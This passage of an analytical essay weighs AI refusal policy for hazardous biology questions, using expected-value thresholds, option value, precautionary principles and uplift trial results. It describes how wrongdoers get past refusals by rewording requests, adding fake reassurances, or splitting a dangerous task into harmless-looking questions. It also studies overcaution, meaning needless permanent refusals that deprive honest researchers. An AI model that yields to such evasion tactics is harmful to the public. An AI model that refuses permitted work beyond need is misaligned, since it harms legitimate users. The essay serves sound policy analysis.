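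Very small estimates also pose a problem because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose a careful analysis puts *q* at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake and that *q* is really one in ten thousand. The overall chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure, almost entirely because of the possible mistake. Both the chance of a mistake and the replacement estimate need justification, so this argument does not support arbitrarily pessimistic figures. But a provider should not rely on an uplift of one in a billion unless it trusts its analysis to a similar degree.

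### One request or a policy

Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 people have sent the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or want to stay safe, and the facts are easy to find, so Claude should probably explain what not to combine. If they ask for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas at home, Claude should be more hesitant. In the formula, the second wording raises both *L* and *q*.

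If each person asks only once, evaluating a policy gives the same verdict as evaluating a single request, because multiplying both sides of the rule by the number of requests doesn't change which side is larger. The verdicts can differ when a wrongdoer can ask again.

In the second case, the expected harm is $100 a request. If 60% of refused wrongdoers get their answer by rewording the question, a refusal prevents only $40 of expected harm, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If half of refused honest users also succeed by rewording, a refusal costs them $10 on average instead of $20, and the threshold drops back to 0.25. Refusals therefore lose most of their value when wrongdoers are much more persistent than honest users, which seems likely on the most dangerous subjects. The provider can recover some of this value by acting on the account after several suspicious attempts. Elkan similarly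 notes that banks benefit from refusing a fraudulent payment because the refusal may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest.

Wrongdoers also learn from repeated attempts which signals the system relies on. Linder and colleagues sent three leading models two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, and all three refused one and carried out the other purely because the opening words differed. They conclude that refusals should depend on a request's technical substance, not its stated purpose.

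An open declaration of malice has a very high likelihood ratio, *L*, because hardly any honest user writes one, and Anthropic reasonably wants Claude to stop helping someone who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a relative. Anyone can type a reassuring statement, though, and once wrongdoers know that it works, they will use it as often as honest people do. Its *L* will then be close to 1. A provider should therefore set its threshold using the *L* that each signal will have after wrongdoers have adapted to it. Signals that are hard to fake, such as a verified employer, will remain more informative.

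A wrongdoer can also divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. Suppose he asks ten. Each has a *q* of one in a million by itself, but together the answers raise his chance of success by one in ten thousand. If the system judges each question separately, the threshold is 20. For the whole series, the benefit to an honest user is $200 and the expected harm is $100, so the threshold is 2. A system that judges each question separately would therefore answer all ten for a person whose behaviour has an *L* of 10, even though it would refuse them all if it judged the series as a whole.

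Linder and colleagues regard this as a limit of their own framework. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, as evidence that many requests, each contributing little, can add up to a serious offensive capability. Rating single requests more accurately would not solve the problem, so they recommend controls that assess requests together. Such controls burden honest users, because a doctoral student working through a topic also asks ten related questions in a row.

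Finally, over ten million requests, good and bad luck with individual users tends to even out, but if the provider has underestimated *q* for a type of question, its policy repeats that error on every question of that type.

The same caution applies when a provider combines several safeguards. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as if it were the last line of defence, which is correct but incomplete. If a classifier behind the model stops nine in ten of the dangerous answers, only a tenth of the uplift remains, so in the second case the model's own threshold can rise from 0.2 to 2. But the people who tune the classifier could reason the same way about the model. If both sides loosen their thresholds because they expect the other to catch the dangerous requests, many will get past both. The provider therefore has to set the two thresholds together, using the share of harmful requests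 that gets through the whole system.

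## What irreversibility adds to the calculation

The single-period formula assumes that a provider's choice between answering a question and refusing it is final. In practice, the provider can also refuse for now, learn more and decide again later. It loses that option once it answers. Economists worked out the value of this kind of option in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about wild land.

### Deciding now or later

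Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to evaluate an irreversible development whose costs are uncertain. In their example, which Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the authorities can either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. They can still allow logging later if they preserve the forest now, but they can't restore it once it has been logged. If they expect to learn more about the forest's value, they lose the chance to use that information by logging now. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should subtract the value of that chance from the expected benefits of logging. The economist Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year.

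The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate choice. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about expected value should still give up something to wait.

In this invented example, an AI provider must decide whether to answer a certain kind of biology question over the next two years. Answering gives honest users 6 units of benefit a year. There is a 10 percent chance that the information will prove hazardous, in which case releasing it does 100 units of harm once, whether the provider releases it this year or next. Answering in both years is therefore worth 12 − 10 = 2. Refusing in both years is worth 0, so a provider that had to commit today would answer.

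Now suppose the provider can refuse for the first year while researchers find out whether the information is hazardous. If it is safe, the provider answers in the second year and gains 6. If it is hazardous, the provider keeps refusing. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is 3.4 more than answering at once, so the option value is 3.4.

| Policy | If the information is safe | If it is hazardous | Expected value |
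|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 12 | −88 | 2 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |

All of the advantage of waiting comes from irreversibility. If the provider could recall its answers at the end of the first year, before anyone had used them to do harm, it should answer at once, even though the possible harm and its probability are the same as before. It would gain 6 in the first year and, if the information proved safe, another 6 in the second, for an expected value of 6 + 5.4 = 11.4.

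The example also shows roughly how much extra caution irreversibility can justify. A provider that had to commit today should answer if the chance of a hazard is below 12 percent, but one that can wait a year and learn should answer today only if the chance is below about 6.4 percent. Option value roughly halves the risk the provider should accept, which is like doubling *k*, the number of wrongful refusals it tolerates for each harmful answer prevented.

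The effect is much larger if the provider can learn quickly. If the research took one month instead of a year, waiting would give up only 0.5 of the benefit, and the provider should wait unless the chance of a hazard was below about 0.6 percent. The provider would then be about twenty times as cautious, but only for that month.

Option value never supports a permanent refusal. The OECD points out that waiting is better than committing to preserve a forest forever, as long as there is some chance that development will prove the better choice. Similarly, in the table, refusing permanently never does better than waiting and sometimes does worse. Anyone who uses option value to defend asymmetric caution is therefore defending a temporary policy, and needs to say what the provider is trying to find out and when it will reconsider.

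### When waiting stops paying

Fisher later named three conditions for an option value, which Sunstein quotes. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must have some prospect of being reduced over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. Refusals on hazardous subjects easily meet the conditions about uncertainty and irreversibility, but it is much less clear whether the provider will learn anything that reduces the uncertainty.

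If it learns nothing in the first year, it faces the same 10 percent chance of a hazard in the second. Answering then would be worth 6 − 10 = −4, so it would keep refusing and would have gained nothing by waiting. Answering at once is better because it is worth 2. Greater uncertainty does not make delay more valuable if the uncertainty will remain after the delay.

Partial learning may not justify waiting either. Suppose the researchers' test never flags safe information as hazardous but detects only half of the hazards. Waiting is then worth only 0.7, and the provider should answer at once. Such a test has to detect about 64 percent of hazards before waiting is worthwhile.

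While refusing to answer, a provider can still run trials of whether its model helps novices with hazardous work, and it can improve its classifier, as Anthropic did before it loosened Fable 5's safeguards. But it learns very little from a year without an attack, because attacks would be rare even under a reckless policy. It also can't observe how much an answer helps researchers until some of them have it.

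A provider can, however, choose something between answering everyone and answering no one. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to change when a developer can build on part of a site. Safe completions and verified access are similar partial options. A provider that gives detailed answers to a few vetted laboratories gets some of the benefit early and learns what the answers are good for, with less risk than if it answered everyone. That weakens the case for a complete refusal, even a temporary one.

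Delay can also do permanent damage. The 6 that the provider gives up in the first year covers ordinary losses, such as slower work, but not deaths from a delayed treatment. Once this additional damage exceeds 3.4, waiting is worth less than 2 and answering at once is better again. The OECD describes a similar problem with postponing action on climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that happens in the meantime.

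During an outbreak, a few weeks' delay for the people developing a treatment could easily outweigh what the provider learns by making them wait. A provider that relies on option value therefore needs a faster route for urgent cases.

Finally, waiting preserves a choice only if nobody else makes it first. The owner of a forest decides whether to fell it, but an AI provider has competitors. Suppose, in the example, that another source may release the same information during the first year, and that any harm would then occur whatever the provider did. The provider should answer at once if the chance of such a release is above about 36 percent. This conclusion is uncomfortable because two providers could both decide to answer, each expecting the other to do so. An agreement among developers to wait would be worth more than a single developer's decision to wait.

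Few researchers have measured option values, and the results vary. The OECD describes a 2002 analysis of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting another year to learn more was over 75 percent of what respondents would pay on average. The Costa Rican result is probably the better guide to most refusals, since estimates of the base rate and the uplift can each be wrong by a factor of ten. The exceptions are refusals that depend on a question a short, reliable test could settle.

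### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein used option theory to make the precautionary principle more definite. He proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should accept a loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. For an AI provider, that loss is the benefit honest users go without while it refuses their requests.

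Sunstein also proposed a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. His paper of the same name (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

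The concern about delay also applies to AI companies, since a strict safeguard annoys customers at launch, while the catastrophe it prevents may be decades away. But the first two reasons justify extra caution only as a correction for bias. A company that has already multiplied a $1 trillion loss by its probability has accounted for the size of the catastrophe, so it should not add a further margin for having overlooked it.

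Each principle has a limit. Sunstein warns that every option, including regulation, may cause irreversible harm. He also accepts that removing the worst possibility sometimes creates more serious problems than it solves.

In his 2008 paper, Sunstein tried to define what people mean by "irreversible". In a trivial sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. A permanent loss can also be unimportant. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but no one proposes a special principle to prevent it.

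Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two more useful ideas in mind: option value, or the idea that some losses are different in kind from a loss of money, so no payment can replace what is gone. People who mourn an extinct species, for example, do not think of its loss as a financial one. The species is still not infinitely valuable, and people still make trade-offs. On this second view, irreversibility affects how people should think about a loss but does not determine how much they should spend to avoid it.

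A provider can later reverse a refusal but not a disclosure, so only refusing preserves option value. The irreplaceability of each victim does not favour either side, because deaths in an epidemic and deaths from a delayed treatment are equally irreversible in this sense.

Flexibility is also sometimes undesirable. Sunstein cites Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song, and calls the benefit of doing this "precommitment value". Anthropic's fixed rule against helping to create biological weapons makes more sense as a precommitment than as an option, since the company doesn't expect to learn that such help is harmless.

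Keeping an option open also raises a question of fairness. Sunstein notes that the burden may fall on the people least able to bear it. In the case of refusals, they may be the researchers who cannot get verified access while the provider decides.

American courts have faced a similar dispute. For years some appeal courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, so they tended to halt a project when an agency had not properly assessed its effects. They made an exception if halting the project would itself do irreparable damage, for instance by delaying the removal of diseased trees until the infection had spread through a forest. In the 1980s the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. It added that environmental injury is often permanent, and that when such injury is likely the balance will usually favour protection. An AI provider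 could treat requests about hazardous biology the same way. It would often refuse because the possible harm is so large, but only after considering the harm that refusing would do.

### Why strong precaution forbids refusal too

Sunstein's best-known objection is to a stronger form of the precautionary principle. *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) distinguishes weak versions, which say only that a lack of decisive evidence is no excuse for failing to regulate, from strong ones, which require governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. He does not object to the weak versions, but he argues that the strong ones forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

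One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the existing American standard might have killed more than 100 people a year. A stricter standard would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six. But spending money also carries a risk, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some disputed estimates imply that one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, so a $200 million rule might kill about 30. Anyone who must avoid every possible risk to life can neither keep the old standard nor adopt the new one.

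The same reasoning applies to AI providers. Answering questions about how viruses spread might contribute to an epidemic, refusing might delay a treatment, and passing the questions to a weaker model carries a little of both risks. A provider that took strong precaution literally therefore couldn't choose any of these options.

Sunstein argues that people overlook this partly because they dislike losses more than they value equivalent gains, so they notice the harm a new activity might do more readily than the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to ignore how likely a frightening outcome is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions far out of proportion to the danger, and some probably increased their risk, for example by driving further.

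Sunstein's objection defeats any argument for refusal that rests only on the possibility of irreversible harm. A defender of refusal can still argue that the worst epidemic would be far worse than the worst delay, or that the danger from answering is more likely than the danger from refusing. But that argument compares two risks, so the defender has to estimate both.

Some philosophers think the objection has been given too much weight. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, replies that it rules out only those versions of the principle that lead to paradox. On his account, failing to take precautions has a moral downside, but so does taking them, because precautions bring costs and risks of their own. A sound principle would specify how much of a moral downside is acceptable. It would also help people judge how long to delay a decision to improve their information. Munthe suggests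 that there may be something wrong with imposing a risk based on information that one could have improved.

This standard demands more of AI companies than it may seem to. It counts against a company that releases an untested model, but also against one that refuses researchers for years without checking whether it needs to.

### When to plan for the worst case

The option-value argument no longer applies if a provider cannot expect to learn anything. Someone who still wants the provider to refuse could turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires no probabilities. In the table above, the worst outcome of answering now is −88, while the worst outcome of either waiting or refusing is 0, so maximin rules out answering now.

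Maximin is far too cautious to use as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore proposed following maximin only under four conditions.

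1. Nobody can estimate how likely the outcomes are, or only very unreliably.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also argues that people who disagree about precautions against climate change mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. Disagreements about refusals are also mostly about whether the conditions hold.

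The likelihoods in dangerous biology are hard to estimate, as Anthropic has acknowledged, but a provider can learn something about them by testing its models and studying what people ask. If it learns enough to have usable probabilities, maximin will no longer be appropriate. Option value therefore supports refusing while a provider is learning, and maximin supports refusing when it has little hope of learning.

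The condition about gains holds for users who would be satisfied with a safe completion, but not for a vaccine researcher who needs the details. Jonathan Aldred's way around this, described in the encyclopedia, is to interpret the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Plausibly, no amount of homework help could make up for a pandemic. But the claim is much harder to defend when the gain is also measured in lives, as in vaccine research.

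An engineered pandemic is clearly unacceptable. However, the option that maximin selects must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a refusal cannot, because a wrongdoer might still succeed with another system or without any. The worst outcome after a refusal is therefore also a pandemic, so comparing only worst outcomes gives no reason to prefer refusing. Insurance does guarantee a minimum, because the policyholder gets paid if the house burns down. To use maximin here, a provider has to consider only the harm that its own answers could cause. That is a defensible view of its responsibilities, but it does not guarantee the public an acceptable outcome.

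The rule would be absurd if it did not require the threat to be realistic. The philosopher Hopster notes that others have called this an "anti-paranoia requirement", because people should not take precautions against every catastrophe that somebody can imagine. Detailed help with a dangerous virus could lead to an epidemic realistically enough for the rule to apply, but answering a question about a blood test could not.

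Gardiner's conditions therefore apply to a small group of requests, where the answer could plausibly help cause a pandemic and a general explanation would serve most honest users nearly as well. Most of the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked at launch do not meet these conditions.

Minimax regret, another rule for decisions without probabilities, gives more weight to lost benefits. The provider works out how far each option falls short of the best one under each outcome, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table, the largest shortfall is 88 for answering now, 12 for refusing permanently, and 6 for waiting, so waiting is the choice under this rule. Maximin gives no reason to prefer waiting to a permanent refusal, so minimax regret seems the better guide for a provider that can't estimate the risk but expects to learn more.

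Some philosophers doubt that any such rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, points to the many precautionary practices in navigation, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

### Precaution under deep uncertainty

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, argues that some natural versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other reasonable rules of choice even when nobody can assign probabilities or compare the values at stake. Defenders often say the principle is meant for these situations, because ordinary decision theory does not work there. Martin Peterson had shown in 2006 that certain precise versions lead to such conflicts, but critics replied that he assumed people could compare every pair of likelihoods and every pair of outcomes. Stewart's proofs extend Peterson's results without those assumptions.

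Under one version of the principle, it is unacceptable to choose an option that is more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe. If the two are equally likely to do so, neither is ruled out. Stewart shows that this version conflicts with the very modest requirement that an option improves if a better outcome becomes more likely and a worse one correspondingly less likely.

Two hypothetical refusal policies illustrate the conflict. Both carry the same small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and they differ in only one way. If no catastrophe occurs, the first will probably lead to a good year for medical research and the second to a poor one. The provider must choose the first under the modest requirement, but may choose either under the precautionary principle because both are equally likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

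A defender could drop the part about equal chances and let the medical benefits break ties. Stewart allows for that reply, but also extends a second result of Peterson's to a version of the principle without that clause. Stewart still leaves room for precaution, and describes an alternative that uses it alongside trade-offs. For refusals, this means that if two classifiers keep the risk of catastrophe equally low, the provider should use the one that blocks fewer honest users.

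A more promising defence gives the worst outcome extra weight without ignoring the others. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that worst-case arguments can support this kind of weighting, and that the precautionary principle is better founded on an aversion to risk than on an aversion to unknown probabilities.

In the two-year example, suppose the provider treats the 10 percent chance of a hazard as 20 percent, because it thinks a disaster deserves more than its proportional weight. Answering now is then worth 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 88 = −8, so the provider should refuse even if it will never learn anything more. Even 13 percent would reverse the decision. This caution does not depend on irreversible disclosure and would apply equally to a danger that everybody fully understood. The provider would have to justify the extra weight to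 the people it refuses, some of whom might reasonably want the same extra weight given to the worst that could happen to them.

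## How much an AI answer adds to what a wrongdoer could already find

An answer that nobody can retract does no damage if the recipient would have done just as well without it. The expected-value rule accounts for this through *q*, the uplift. Researchers have been trying to measure uplift since 2023, mostly in biology, and have found much more of it in tasks done on a computer than in laboratory work.

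### Tests, experts and trials

Knowledge tests provide the most easily gathered evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains questions about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. Expert virologists average about 22 percent on it, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58 percent for that model. A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that knows less than a specialist can hardly replace one. A high score is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show that a beginner could use the knowledge. Models now beat experts on most biology tests, so METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers the tests insufficient on their own for judging risk.

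In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They develop a harmful scenario with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it is as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Experts can judge long projects that quizzes don't cover, but usually few experts take part, and often nobody attempts the same project without the model for comparison.

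Researchers make that comparison with a randomised trial. They assign people by chance to work with an AI model or with the internet alone, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that uplift in this sense also covers help that people put to good use, so the term is broader here than in the formula.

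The size of the uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a tougher comparison, in which the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan more than Kimi K3, a rival model, already did. Anthropic's comparison shows how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do. Reflection's is more relevant to refusal policy, because someone refused by one system can use whatever else is available today. However, Reflection's trial was small and its result was not statistically significant.

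### Novices at a keyboard

Early trials found little evidence that language models added to what a wrongdoer could already find. RAND, a research institute, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

By 2025 the evidence had changed. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude models with their safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than those written with the internet alone and had substantially fewer errors that would have made the plan fail.

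In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program, had scientific training that was either basic or outside biology, and worked either with AI or without it throughout. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

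On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. This result is less impressive because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had ample time. But the models alone often outscored the novices using them, so more skilful users could probably have got more help. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

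It is easier to get help with a question that has a known answer than with a whole project. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested help with whole projects on a much larger scale in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people, most with a little college science, to write plans for a fictional attacker with a limited budget. One group had a search engine, another had a pre-release model, and a third planned without the model one day and revised the plan with it the next. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

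The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. Only the radiological domain met this criterion. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, even though the experts rated 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology cases as reaching expert-level instruction. A model can evidently produce expert-level text without improving a novice's plan much more than a search engine would. The criterion was strict, however, so the domains that failed it may still have had a real but smaller uplift. After Amazon retrained the model to address the radiological result, it no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers retested it.

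### Novices at the bench

None of these people had to make anything work. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial in which participants did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Their only training was in safety and how to use AI. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

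Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Members of the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

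So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

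Records of what participants typed suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The author also warns that such trials may underestimate what a model can do for someone who has learned to use it well. Two-fifths of the AI group, for instance, never uploaded a photograph of their work. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way, so the models it tested were already out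 of date when Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026.

Converting a ratio such as 1.32 into *q*, the absolute increase in the chance of success, also requires a baseline, which is the wrongdoer's chance of succeeding without AI. As an illustration, if a novice's baseline were 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.32 would give a *q* of about 1 in 310,000, and a ratio of 2.35, the top of the range, would give about 1 in 74,000. If the baseline were 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 1.32 would give a *q* of about 1 in 3,100. The trial measured a baseline for some of the laboratory work, but nobody has measured one for a whole attack.

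In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably thought that much of the risk comes from people who aren't held back by a lack of laboratory skill, or that novices face other obstacles.

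### The newer models

Most of the evidence on 2026 models comes from the companies that make them. The system card for Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons experience, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have ruined it. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Opus 4.6, and wrote significantly better procedures than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure. More than a dozen experts also red-teamed the model, and their median rating was 2.

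Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how dangerous a model is in this field. The known-weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing weapons. The new-weapons threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new ones. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, as past the known-weapons threshold, though it said this was hard to establish with full confidence. It judged the model just short of the new-weapons threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

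The most striking evidence came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert AI user, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one beat all three that had one. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

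Six teams is a small sample, though. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists instead scored marginally higher, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results suggest that the model narrows the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist. Neither exercise included a group without AI or tested whether the designs would work.

In August 2026 Anthropic said, without its earlier hedge, that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. The June system card supports this claim better for trained people than for beginners. Anthropic concluded there that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances. Five teams of non-experts who planned a catastrophic scenario with the model reported moderate to high uplift, but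 every plan had critical gaps.

The August statement also mentions state weapons programmes, which have the most use for original research. But Anthropic thinks a determined state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it. A stricter refusal threshold would not prevent that.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the new-weapons threshold. But they objected that this conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgments of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of it. The ratings from the three chemists who red-teamed the model give this complaint some support, since two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0. Anthropic had already acknowledged,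 when it assessed Mythos Preview, that its capability assessments increasingly rest on subjective judgment.

This subjectivity doesn't favour either side. If three experts can differ between 0 and 3, the true uplift could be well above or well below Anthropic's estimate.

Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5 for biology, but Anthropic treats both models as past the known-weapons threshold. Switching models therefore withholds only what Fable 5 adds to Opus 5, mainly help with original research. Other safeguards have to prevent help with known weapons.

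### Skill, materials and organisation

Sceptics think this focus on information is misplaced. They argue that somebody who wants to make a biological weapon needs hands-on skill, suitable materials, a place to work, and enough organisation to avoid being caught, and that an AI answer provides none of these.

The laboratory trial gives them good evidence. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no reason to hide. Real wrongdoers would have to obtain the laboratory and materials themselves and work in secret. Anthropic's non-expert teams who planned with Mythos 5 got the least help with acquiring materials and with production. Anthropic also stresses that experts would find it difficult to carry out even a perfect written procedure for the virus in its Mythos Preview trial.

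Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without the usual training. But it involved chemistry, not biology, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

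Better evidence for their view comes from people who had no AI. In a small trial Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory procedures, including those with only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. A lack of tacit skill is apparently less of a barrier to some tasks than experts had assumed.

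That finding gives only limited support for refusing to explain techniques. If a novice can learn a technique from a video, an AI system that refuses to explain it prevents very little. The finding matters more for help with planning, because the lower the practical barriers are, the more a wrongdoer's success depends on having a sound plan.

How much an AI answer adds to an attacker's chance of success depends on what else the attacker has. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker needs a sound plan, laboratory skill and materials, and that these are independent. A novice has a 1 percent chance of producing a sound plan and a 10 percent chance of having each of the others, so the chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 4 percent, the chance of success rises by 3 in 10,000. If the attacker instead has a 90 percent chance of having the skill, the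 same improvement in planning adds 27 in 10,000.

Practical obstacles therefore reduce uplift but do not eliminate it, and they reduce it least for people who have already overcome them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The Mythos 5.1 card similarly reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward.

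Yet almost all the careful trials have tested beginners. METR's author urges researchers to start designing trials with experts now, but concedes that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define. Until someone runs such a trial in a laboratory, we will know less about how much AI helps experts than about how much it helps beginners, even though experts could plausibly benefit most.

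Models can also help with some practical obstacles. Red-teamers found Mythos 5.1 very strong on logistics and other operational matters, and participants in the Active Site trial could photograph their work and ask what had gone wrong. But on present evidence, models help far more with planning than with obtaining materials or getting a procedure to work. The sceptics are right that this keeps *q* small for most beginners. Their case is weaker if they conclude that *q* is negligible for a trained biologist with access to a laboratory.

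### "It is already public"

The trials directly test the argument, often made against refusals, that the information is on the internet anyway, because their comparison groups had internet access. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices without AI were about a quarter as accurate as those with it, even though they could use every search engine and online textbook. If public availability were all that mattered, the two groups would have done equally well.

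That gap fits Anthropic's argument that a model can pick out reliable material for a beginner who can't judge it alone. A model can also combine material from fields that one person would seldom know. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it compressed weeks of reading across disciplines into one session. Some who tested Mythos 5 said it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand", all of it within published knowledge.

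Speed is part of what a model adds. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) judges the uplift in real cases of misuse by how much faster, more widely and more deeply a wrongdoer could operate with AI. Speed matters because somebody who would need six months to assemble the same material alone may lose interest, run out of money or attract police attention in that time.

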